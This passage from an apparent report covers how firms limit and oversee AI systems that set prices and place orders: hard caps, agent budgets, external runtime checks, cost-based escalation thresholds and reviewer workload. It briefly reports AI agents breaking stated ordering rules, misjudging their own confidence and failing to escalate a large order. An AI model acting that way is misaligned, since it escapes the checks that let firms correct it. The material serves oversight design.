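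Limits can have side effects. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe the rules for Zara's clearance sales, which last about 10 to 12 weeks. Tops that cost the same during the season, say €19.95, must be marked down together to the same price. They may fall to the current price of tops that used to cost €14.95, but not below it. Prices also cannot rise. These rules keep prices orderly for customers, but the shop cannot undo an excessive markdown because increases are banned. A firm with such a ban has more reason to limit the size of each cut.

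Two limits can also conflict. Suppose a shop sells a product for €100, and a supplier's price rise lifts the floor to €130. If prices may rise by only 10% a day, tomorrow's ceiling is €110. Because the clipping formula applies the ceiling last, it returns €110 whatever the AI proposes, and the shop sells below its floor. The firm has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

Exposure limits catch decisions that are reasonable one at a time but harmful together. The retailer that sold out of swimwear after a cold start to the season could have limited each discount to 30% and still discounted the whole range. Limiting how much of the range was discounted at once would have left it some stock for the summer.

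Clipping suits single numbers better than decisions with several parts. If the AI gives 500 of the 600 infusion pumps to the distributor and a limit cuts that to 300, the other 200 pumps stay in the warehouse unless something reassigns them. The optimiser therefore needs to apply the limit while it divides the stock, and the hard limit outside it should serve as a final check. Clipping doesn't work for limits on scope, such as a list of approved suppliers, because no approved supplier is "nearest" to an unapproved one. The software has to block the order and either pass it to a person or take a fallback action.

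The reason for a limit often suggests when it should expire. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an algorithm proposes $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, and the station manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. If that station raises its price to $5.30, the manager no longer has a reason for the cap, but it will hold the price down until somebody removes it. A cap that expires every morning is a nuisance to renew, so if the firm can collect the other station's price, it would be better to tie the cap to that.

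Some limits come from outside the firm, such as emergency price caps or the RealPage judgment's restrictions on rent-setting software. The firm shouldn't loosen these limits, even if a replay of old decisions suggests that they cost money.

### A budget for AI agents in a supply chain

Some experimental evidence supports limits on total spending, though it comes from a simulation. For *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and four other researchers had AI agents play the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain. A case in storage costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Shipments take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers actually buy.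 Players who run short tend to forget the beer already on its way and order too much.

The agents used large language models, AI systems trained on text. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with identical customer demand and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. In the best set-up, the agents' costs were 80% below the students' average.

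Comparing the agents with the average student team makes them look better than they were, because a few teams did very badly. The student teams spent an average of $3,207 in the 20-week game, but the median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini, with no special help, averaged $2,142, so it beat the student average but did worse than the median team.

Each agent then received a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. Average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already had the lowest costs. (The detailed results list the Qwen figures for this game under a different model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.) In a longer, 25-week game, the budget reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%, so the 3% may understate how much a budget can help a good model.

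Without a budget, an agent could do well in one game and badly in the next under the same conditions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 over 25 weeks but reached $8,644 in its worst game. The standard deviation of costs divided by their average, a measure of this instability, was 26% for Qwen-3 4B and 45% for GPT-5 mini. For Llama 4 Maverick, it is 46% in the paper's text and 52% in a table, apparently because the first figure comes from 20-week games and the second from 25-week games. The budget reduced Llama's figure from 46% to 37% and Qwen's from 26% to 12%.

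The agents' orders also became more erratic further up the chain and later in the game. Across the 30 runs, the retailer's orders differed only slightly, but the distributor's and factory's differed a great deal, even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. A small difference in one order changes how much stock the firms have and owe, which affects their later orders.

The researchers use a simplified model to work out how quickly this can grow. Let λ be the weight that a firm's forecast puts on the latest order it received, and let θ be the number of weeks of forecast sales that it aims to cover with stock. When random variation enters one firm's orders, the minimum variance it causes further up the chain grows at each step by a factor of

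Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

If λ is 0.2 and θ is 3, Γ is 2.6. The factory is three steps above the retailer, so the minimum variance grows by a factor of 2.6³, or nearly 18, between them. This is a good reason to limit the retailer's orders as well as the factory's, even though the retailer's look fairly steady.

Asking the model for each order 10 times, or even 100 times, and using the most common answer did not make the results more stable. This method removes random errors, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the answers share, such as ignoring beer that is already on its way.

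A budget does not correct that mistake either, but it limits how much beer the agent can order because of it. Further training of Qwen-3 4B in simulated games that rewarded low costs reduced its average cost over 25 weeks from $1,585 to $952, compared with about $1,240 with a budget alone. The training required cost data from the whole supply chain. A firm that uses someone else's closed model may be unable to retrain it but can still impose a budget.

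A real firm would find this budget harder to choose than the researchers did, because they knew total customer demand in advance and set the budget at twice that amount. A firm would have to forecast demand, and if its forecast were much too low, the budget would cause shortages. A fixed total also lets an agent spend most of the money in one week, so the firm may want to limit individual orders too.

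The models date from 2025 and stronger ones now exist, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a budget would save today. But a model with better average results can still be inconsistent. Llama 4 Maverick's costs were 82% lower than an older Llama model's, and its results still varied widely.

### Why limits belong outside the model

A model might not follow the limits a firm writes into its instructions. In the Beer Game, two of the models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but a grocer that places 10,000 orders a day would still have 100 violations a day if its model broke the rules 1% of the time. A separate program that compares each order with a maximum will catch every order above it, provided all orders have to pass through the program.

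The check should also be separate from any other software that might fail. If the sellers on Amazon had relied on a price floor inside the repricing tool, the fault that lowered their prices might have disabled the floor too. A check just before a price goes live would not have depended on the tool.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which separate software checks each action before an agent takes it. The software also tracks the agent's earlier actions, which is essential for a budget because twenty orders of €5,000 may each be acceptable even though the firm would never approve spending €100,000. Permissions expire, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own authority. If a planning agent may spend €20,000 with ten suppliers, it cannot authorise an ordering agent to spend €30,000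 or use an eleventh supplier.

In Tallam's prototype, each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave out the checks. Tallam works for an AI company, Kamiwaza, and has not tested the full design with working agents.

The design blocks an action unless it passes every check, so a breakdown in the checking software would hold up every shipment of infusion pumps. The firm needs a fallback action for that case and for escalations that no one answers.

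Even a perfectly enforced limit does not ensure that the AI chooses well within the allowed range. If the coat shop's software prices every coat at €46 on the first day of winter, it stays within the limits on price level but loses most of the season's profit.

### When a limit binds often

A limit binds when it changes what the AI would have done. If a shop chooses a ceiling that would have affected 1% of last year's sound proposals, it should expect the ceiling to bind about that often. If it binds on 15% of proposals, either the AI has started to make mistakes or the market has changed and the ceiling is out of date. The final prices may look normal in either case, so the shop needs to record the AI's proposals as well as the prices charged.

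Rotman Insights Hub describes a simple rule for petrol stations: charge the AI's price or the market average, whichever is lower. If the AI's price is above the average every day, the station always charges the average and gains nothing from the AI. In that case, the AI's model probably doesn't account for competitors, which tends to make its prices too high. The station should then try to correct the model or stop paying for the AI.

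If the ceiling is too low, the sales data may not show it, because a shop that never charges more than €120 for a coat does not find out how many it would sell at €130. The optimiser's shadow price estimates what a higher ceiling would earn, but it depends on the same demand forecast as the AI's proposal. If the forecast is too optimistic, both the estimate and the proposal will be too high. The shop can get better evidence by raising the ceiling for a few randomly chosen coats and comparing their profits with those of the rest.

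## Setting the triggers that pass a decision to a person

Even within its limits, an AI system will propose some actions that a person should check. Checking all of them would cost too much, so the firm needs a rule for choosing which ones to escalate. The basic rule is to escalate an action when the firm can expect to lose more without a review than the review would cost.

### Deriving the threshold

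Suppose an AI system proposes an order and estimates a probability *p* that the order is right. If the order is wrong, the firm loses the error cost. If a person reviews it first, the firm pays the review cost. For now, we assume the reviewer is always right.

Acting alone costs nothing when the AI is right and the full error cost when it is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × error cost. A review costs the same whatever happens. The firm should therefore escalate when

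(1 − *p*) × error cost > review cost

Dividing both sides by the error cost and rearranging gives a threshold, *p*\*, below which the order should go to a person:

*p*\* = 1 − review cost / error cost

If a planner earns $60 an hour and takes 15 minutes to review an order, the review costs $15. (*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates review costs the same way.) If a wrong order costs $600, the confidence threshold is 1 − 15/600, or 97.5%. When the AI is 96% sure, the expected loss is $24, which is more than the review costs, so the planner should review the order. At 99%, the expected loss is $6, so the AI should go ahead.

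*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which the cost of declining varies from case to case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the AI's confidence is accurate.

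### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Reviewers miss things. If a fraction *r* of orders are still wrong after review, reviewing costs the firm the planner's time plus *r* × error cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works out what this does to the threshold:

*p*\* = 1 − *r* − review cost / error cost

The threshold in the example falls from 0.975 to 0.965 if the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, and to 0.925 if the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. The firm should therefore send an order at 95% confidence to the more accurate reviewer, but let the AI place it if the only alternative is the less accurate one.

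*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches the same formula for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one, and adds the cost of the remaining work. If finishing the task alone would cost another $6, the threshold rises by 6/600, or 0.01, because handing over now saves that $6.

A reviewer's overall error rate can be a misleading guide to their performance on escalated cases, which tend to be hard. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that escalation improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the escalated cases. They tested this on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days it would have escalated, so escalating them to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse.

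The formula also treats the reviewer's mistakes as unrelated to the AI's. A planner with automation bias may catch only half of the AI's errors and add none of her own. Each review then prevents half of the expected loss, so the threshold is 1 − 15/300, or 0.95.

### Larger orders and larger price changes

One threshold cannot suit every order. If a wrong order costs 12% of its value and a review still costs $15, the AI should act alone only above these levels of confidence:

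| Order value | Cost if wrong | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 1% of the time | Reviewer wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12 | Never review | Never review | Never review |
| $500 | $60 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| $5,000 | $600 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.925 |
| $50,000 | $6,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9875 | 0.9475 |

Reviewing the $100 order costs more than the firm could lose on it. For the $50,000 order, the cost of the planner's time hardly affects the threshold, which is close to her own accuracy. Cutting her error rate from 5% to 1% would save an average of $240 on each order of that size, so a firm with large orders should focus more on finding accurate reviewers than on reducing the cost of reviews.

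For prices, the threshold should rise faster. If each extra dollar on the price loses a shop the same number of sales, the profit lost to a wrong price grows with the square of the error. If a price that is $2 off loses $20 of profit, one that is $10 off loses $500. When a review costs $15, the AI needs to be only 25% sure to make a $2 change without review, but 97% sure to make a $10 change. The hotel managers who accepted price recommendations with a single click did the opposite, accepting large changes most readily.

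The direction of a mistake can matter as much as its size. In the main scenario that Yu and colleagues tested, missing a day when the river is dangerously warm carries 100 times the penalty of a review, while a false alarm carries three times the penalty. The model can therefore classify the river as safe without a review only if the probability that it is safe is at least 99%, but it can classify the river as too warm without a review if that probability is at least 67%. A manufacturer might likewise require more confidence for cutting an order of infusion pumps than for increasing it, because a shortage does more harm than storing extra pumps for a month.

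### Why the confidence has to be accurate

These thresholds depend on calibration, meaning how closely the AI's reported confidence matches how often it is right. If an AI reports 98% confidence but is right on only 95% of orders, the firm skips the $15 review and takes an expected loss of $30 per order. That is $15 more than the review would have cost, or $15,000 over 1,000 orders. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the AI reports 95% confidence but is right 99% of the time, the firm pays $15 to avoid an expected loss of $6.

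DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the AI's confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the AI is always three points too confident, a threshold of 0.975 works like one of 0.945. The firm can correct this by comparing the AI's past confidence with how often it was right. Accuracy matters most near the threshold, because the decision depends only on which side of it the confidence falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. With a threshold of 0.975, however, the firm has to distinguish 0.96 from 0.99, which takes many past cases.

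The confidence compared with the threshold must also refer to the whole decision. If an order has 20 lines and the AI's confidence in each line is 99.5%, its confidence in the entire order should be only about 90%, assuming mistakes on different lines are unrelated. A firm that compares 99.5% with its threshold will send out orders that a planner should have reviewed.

### How well language models judge when to escalate

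An AI agent built on a language model may have no calculated probability to report, so some firms will tell it to ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models handle this choice. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions and, after each prediction, choose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

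In most runs, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then calculated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. Thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so those two would be expected to escalate most cases even when the prediction was certain to be right. Model size did not explain the differences. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 38 points below the smaller GPT-5-nano's, while the larger of two Qwen models had a threshold 25 points above the smaller one's.

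In these runs, the researchers had not told the models what errors and reviews cost, so a low figure was not in itself a mistake. But a firm that switches models without changing its instructions could find that far more or far fewer cases reach its staff.

Two of the models also faced a test with stated costs. They learned that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. This is how often each made the right choice, with and without the stated costs and extra reasoning before answering:

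| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write in their introduction that stating the costs alone has no effect, which is roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5-mini. They also call the combination near-optimal, although GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, while the others used 250.

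The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. The researchers removed the accuracy information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. A firm should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of decision, such as decisions about new products and decisions about established ones.

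The most effective method was to train Qwen3.5-9B on examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not seen in training. When the prompt did not give the accuracy, the model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up a figure, usually 75% to 85%. Without the accuracy information, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when errors cost four times as much as reviews.

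So training taught the model to apply the formula, but not to estimate accurately how likely it was to be right. Ordinary software can apply the formula without training, so a firm would do better to let software make the comparison, using the AI's record on similar past cases as *p*, than to rely on the model to decide when to escalate. All the tasks had two possible answers, and stronger models now exist, so the percentages may not carry over to a pricing agent. The firm can run the same kind of test on the model it plans to use.

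### Triggers that do not rely on the AI's confidence

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence. For this reason, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, separately counts errors made at 90% confidence or more. Other triggers can catch some of these errors, and an audit of cases that were never escalated can reveal more.

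The numbers in this table are starting points that a firm should adjust to its own costs.

| Trigger | Measurable form | Example | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Value of one order, or of all orders this week, above a set amount | An order over $10,000 | The usual large order before Christmas | Many small orders, if the check covers only single ones |
| Irreversibility | Undoing the action tomorrow would cost more than 20% of its value | An order for custom-made parts | Custom parts that the firm uses every month | An order with free cancellation that ships within the hour |
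| Inputs unlike past data | Further from the average past case than 95% of past cases were | A 40% discount in November | A rare combination that makes no difference to demand | Familiar inputs that now affect demand differently |
| Disagreement between models | Two forecasts differ by more than 25% | One model predicts 400 sales and another 600 | The second model is simply worse | Both models learned from the same faulty data |
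| A limit that binds | At least 5 of the last 100 proposals hit a limit that should affect 1% | The AI keeps proposing coat prices above the ceiling | A real rise in demand | A bad price inside the permitted range |
| Outside event | A supplier is three days late, or an official alert covers its region | A port closes | A fire at a factory that makes nothing the firm buys | A problem that the supplier keeps quiet |

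**Exposure.** The escalation formula can also set the dollar threshold for this trigger. If the AI is wrong on 1% of orders and a review costs $15, a review pays for itself when a wrong order would cost more than $1,500. If a wrong order costs 12% of its value, the threshold is an order value of $12,500. The supply-chain rules in *Think Before You Act* require approval for orders above $10,000 on the grounds that large orders carry significant financial risk. With the same review cost and 12% loss, that threshold would suit an AI that is wrong on 1.25% of orders.

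**Irreversibility.** Those rules also require a person to confirm every irreversible action, such as a purchase order. Taken literally, this requirement would send a $50 milk order to a manager and make the $10,000 limit redundant. Basing the trigger on the cost of undoing an action avoids this, because most small orders cost little to undo or absorb.

In *A2H*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way for AI agents to contact people. One trigger is that an action is irreversible. Another is a limit on the number of steps an agent may take without finishing, which is easy to measure and catches an agent stuck in a loop. They also include a confidence trigger, set at 0.8 in their example, where an agent cannot tell which of two files controls a live online checkout. By the formula, 0.8 is right only if a mistake costs five times as much as a review, and breaking a shop's checkout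 would probably cost far more than that.

**Inputs unlike past data.** Yu and colleagues measured how unusual a case's inputs were with the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how far a case lies from the average past case, taking account of how the inputs usually vary together. A 40% discount on coats in November can therefore lie far from the average if a shop often offers that discount and often sells coats in November, but rarely does both at once. They set the trigger at the distance that 95% of the cases in the model's training data fell within, so it flagged the other 5%.

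The model's trigger flagged every case at ten other river stations. It had correctly detected that the stations were unfamiliar, but its flags no longer showed which days needed attention. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewer made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A retailer that expands into a new country could have the same problem, so it should plan to review most decisions there until it has local data.

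This trigger also misses changes that don't affect the inputs. If a competitor opens across the street, the shop loses customers even though its price, stock and weather data look the same as they did last week.

**Disagreement between models.** When two models disagree, the firm can combine their estimates into one probability and apply the usual rule. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) studies how to combine two estimates of the chance that something is wrong before comparing the result with the review cost. Suppose one model puts the chance of a bad order at 0.5% and another puts it at 6%. Their simple average is 3.25%, which is above the 2.5% at which a $15 review of a possible $600 error pays for itself, so a person reviews the order. Taking the geometric average of their odds, which is also common, gives 1.8%, and the order goes through without review. The choice of method costs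 money only when the two methods lead to different actions, so a firm can replay past orders to see how often this happens.

A cluster of blocked prices is more significant than a single one, which may mean little. If a price ceiling is expected to block 1% of proposals, and the proposals are independent of one another, the chance that it blocks five or more out of 100 is about 1 in 300. When that happens, the trigger should send a person the whole pattern and the blocked proposals as one case, instead of sending each proposal separately.

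The AI's confidence score is least useful as a trigger for outside events, because the AI may not have the data that would lower the score. These events therefore need a trigger with its own source of information, such as delivery records, port notices or a button that a buyer can press after a worrying call from a supplier. The trigger should apply only to the affected products. A firm that records which suppliers provide which parts can pause 40 orders after a factory fire and let the other 4,000 go through.

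Adding triggers does not always improve the system. If six triggers each wrongly flag 2% of orders independently, together they send more than 11% of all orders to reviewers unnecessarily. In the river study, a model that combined six kinds of warning signal ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, but it cost 0.567 units a day instead of 0.416 and sent 44% of days to a reviewer instead of 31%. Across 12 prediction models, Yu and colleagues could not establish that the extra signals beat well-calibrated confidence. Their costs were illustrative and they studied a single task, but a firm should still replay old cases with and without each new trigger, and keep the trigger only if it improves the results.

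### A small test of the supplier-disruption trigger

The rule in *Think Before You Act* that sends supplier changes to a manager during a disruption is an outside-event trigger. To test it, the researchers added written rules to the instructions of the AI agents in Flowr, the supermarket supply system, and ran four scenarios ten times each with different wording. In the disruption scenario, the agent correctly escalated the supplier change in all ten runs.

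Ten runs are too few to show that the trigger is reliable. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten trials that is 26%. An agent that failed to escalate one disruption in four would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time. The test also started with the disruption already flagged, and noticing it may be the harder part in practice.

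The other scenarios had two errors, for an overall score of 38 out of 40. In one, the agent failed to escalate a $45,000 order even though it had the $10,000 rule. According to the researchers, it found the right rules but drew the wrong conclusion from them. They report an escalation precision of 100%, which means that all 19 escalations were justified. Precision doesn't count the missed escalation.

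The researchers argue that rules work better as part of an agent's reasoning than as an external check, but they did not compare the two. A hard limit would have caught the $45,000 order every time, and a fixed check could apply the disruption rule just as reliably once somebody has set the flag. The agent's reasoning is more useful for explaining the case to the manager. The researchers themselves recommend adding a fixed check where a firm cannot tolerate any variation.

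### Certifying a threshold on a limited number of cases

After choosing a threshold, a firm still needs evidence that the decisions above it are good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the AI is wrong on less than 2.5% of orders, the firm needs to check 119 orders and find no errors. For a rate below 0.1%, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a figure of about 2,995 orders, again with no errors. Orders from the same supplier tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent orders.

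A firm with little evidence has to set a cautious threshold. In one test in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the selected threshold escalated 32% of cases when the researchers had 96 labelled examples, but only 13% when they had 384.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a method for setting these triggers that comes with a guarantee. In the systems they study, one AI model answers a question and a second scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer. The firm has to choose the passing score and the number of attempts to allow before the task goes to an expert. With three possible passing scores and up to ten attempts, there are 30 possible rules.

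The method works in these steps:

1. The firm runs the system on a random sample of tasks, assigning each task one of the three passing scores at random.
2. Whenever an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is right. The firm stops after a number of judgements that it fixed in advance.
3. For each of the 30 rules, the firm calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the highest level it will tolerate.
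4. It approves a rule only if this probability is very small. Testing 30 rules gives a bad one 30 chances to look good by luck, so the standard is stricter than it would be for a single rule.
5. It uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, every task goes to an expert.

Suppose the firm tolerates an error rate of 5%, and experts find one error among 100 answers that a rule would have released. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding at most one error would be 3.7%. The chance of finding at most two errors among 200 answers would be 0.2%. Under Cho and Sun's settings, a rule that allows all ten attempts passes whenever this chance is below about 1.1%, so two errors among 200 is good enough. One error among 100 might not be, even though the observed error rate is 1% in both cases.

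In return, the firm gets a guarantee that, with at least 90% probability, the rule it selects has a true error rate of at most 5%. The firm does not need to know how either model works or to trust the scores.

Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about company financial reports. With 1,000 judgements, it released an average of 2.5% of answers without review, because in 27 of 30 repetitions it approved no rule. With 5,000 judgements, it released 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases. Four simpler rules that relied on a run of high scores released 77% to 87% of answers but broke the 5% limit, and the two that met it released 1.3% or less.

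On a set of 1,676 harder questions, the method approved nothing under the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements. The best rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the researchers' data, but 800 judgements were too few to show that it was safe. A firm whose AI releases nothing should find out whether the AI is too weak or there are too few judgements to show that it is safe, before it abandons the AI or stops collecting judgements.

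At $15 each, 5,000 judgements cost $75,000. If the firm then saves a $15 review on a quarter of its tasks, it needs 20,000 tasks to recover the money, unless its experts were already checking every answer. This study took its judgements from grading software and checks by the researchers, so it did not test how consistent real experts would be.

The firm also has to choose the tolerated error rate, and the escalation formula can help. If a wrong order costs $600, an error rate of 5% costs an average of $30 an order, twice the price of a review. A limit of 2.5% would make more sense, because the average loss at that rate is $15, the same as the price of a review. But the closer the limit is to the AI's actual error rate, the more judgements the firm needs. In Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 judgements were enough when the gap was five percentage points, but a gap of one point required 16,300.

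The guarantee holds only if the tasks are independent, future tasks come from the same mix as the sample, and both models stay the same. A supply firm may not meet these conditions, for example if a vendor updates one of the models.

A disruption can break the other two assumptions. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1.2% of orders in normal weeks. Then a port closes, affecting one order in ten. The AI gets half of those orders wrong because it still assumes the old delivery times, yet its confidence may not change. Its overall error rate rises to about 6%, above the certified limit. The errors are also no longer independent, since one outdated delivery time can cause errors in 200 orders on the same morning.

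An outside-event trigger should therefore suspend the certified threshold for the affected orders, however confident the AI is. The firm can send those orders to a planner or, if there are too many, apply a fallback action it chose in advance. When the port reopens, the firm should check a fresh sample before restoring the threshold, because suppliers may have permanently changed their routes and delivery times.

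## Matching escalations to the people who must answer them

A threshold can be right for each case and still escalate more cases than people can review. Suppose a retailer's AI system makes 20,000 price changes a day and escalates 2% of them. At 6 minutes each, those 400 cases take 40 hours to review. Five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases have 30 hours, enough for 300 cases. The backlog therefore grows by 100 cases a day and reaches 500 after five days. If the AI escalates 1.2% instead, the 240 cases take 24 hours, or 80% of capacity.

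### Why waits climb before the team is full

Leaving a fifth of the reviewers' time free may look wasteful, but waits grow steeply as it disappears. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × variability factor × average review time

Load is the share of capacity in use. The variability factor is 0.5 if all reviews take the same time and 1 if the standard deviation of review times equals their average. The table uses a factor of 1 and assumes that cases arrive at random, that each reviewer has a separate queue and that unfinished cases carry over to the next day.

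| Share escalated | Cases a day | Load | Average wait | Cases that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 150 | 50% | 6 minutes | Under 1% |
| 1.2% | 240 | 80% | 24 minutes | 11% |
| 1.35% | 270 | 90% | 54 minutes | 33% |
| 1.425% | 285 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 58% |
| 2% | 400 | 133% | Keeps growing | Eventually all |

If the five reviewers share one queue, no case waits behind a slow review while another reviewer is free, so the average wait falls to about 3 minutes at 80% load and 21 minutes at 95%.

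Waits grow because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. Five unexpected cases add 30 minutes of work. At 80% load, a reviewer has 12 spare minutes an hour and catches up in two and a half hours. At 95%, she has 3 spare minutes an hour and needs ten hours, and by then more unexpected cases have probably arrived.

A disruption adds cases just when staff are busiest. Suppose a port closure raises the retailer's 240 cases to 360, each case takes 8 minutes instead of 6, and two of the five reviewers spend the day on the phone to suppliers. The work doubles to 48 hours while capacity falls to 18 hours, so the load rises from 80% to 267%.

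Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that they should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. The same checks had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since started giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can proceed more decisively.

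### Fitting the load to the team

One remedy is to escalate only cases with a larger expected loss. The escalation formula normally counts a reviewer's pay as the review cost. When the team is full, reviewing one case means leaving another, so the review cost should reflect the shadow price of the reviewer's time, which is the loss that time could prevent on another case. If six minutes of review cost $6 in pay but could prevent a $20 loss elsewhere, the firm should escalate a case only if its expected loss is above $20. For a price change that would cost $200 if it were wrong, this lowers the confidence threshold for escalation from 97% to 90%.

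The right escalation threshold depends on the length of the review queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose sending a social media post to a reviewer only if the harm avoided outweighs the extra congestion, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A retailer that used this rule would review even minor cases on a quiet day, but only serious ones when a port closure had lengthened the queue. In simulations, the rule did better than rules that ignored congestion, though Lykouris and Weng assume reviewers never make mistakes.

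If the firm does not raise the bar for review, reviewers may raise it themselves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an overloaded reviewer who wants to keep work moving should let more cases through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer's load doubled, and people increasingly approved code without comment. Developers did not have to undo more changes afterwards, so the lighter reviews did no visible harm, perhaps because automated reviewers had taken over much of the checking. But a manager who counted only completed reviews would not have noticed that people were checking less.

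The firm can also rank the queue by the expected loss that each minute of review would prevent. Reviewing a case with $60 at stake in 20 minutes prevents $3 of loss a minute, while reviewing one with $40 at stake in 5 minutes prevents $8 a minute, so the second case should come first. Deadlines and links between cases can change this order. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Similarly, a planner should decide whether a supplier can still deliver before reviewing the orders that depend on it.

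Grouping similar cases can save even more time. Reviewing 200 orders individually after a port closure delays them all takes 20 hours at 6 minutes each. A planner who spends half an hour finding out the new delivery time can settle all of them together. Her answer deserves a second check because a mistake would affect all 200 orders.

Hiring is slower, and each extra review costs more than the time spent on it. To review all 400 cases at 80% load, the retailer needs 50 hours of capacity, 20 more than it has. At $60 an hour, the extra hours cost $1,200 a day and allow 160 more reviews, so each one costs $7.50 instead of the $6 it would cost at full load. If the retailer wants prompt answers, it should use $7.50 in the escalation formula.

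*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the firm should add reviewers, pause low-priority AI agents or slow the system down. For example, a retailer might halve its escalations without changing any trigger by repricing its products twice a day instead of four times.

### Letting the AI look for the answer first

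Sometimes an AI escalates to get a fact that it could find by itself. An agent that buys parts, for example, may not have been told the longest delivery time its manager will accept. It can ask her or search earlier orders. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out which it should do.

For an agent with no other work to do, the best policy has two thresholds, both of which count failed searches. The first tells the agent when to ask. The second tells it when to stop searching while it waits for the answer. Until then, it should search again whenever the manager is unavailable, because

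chance of success × (cost of her answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

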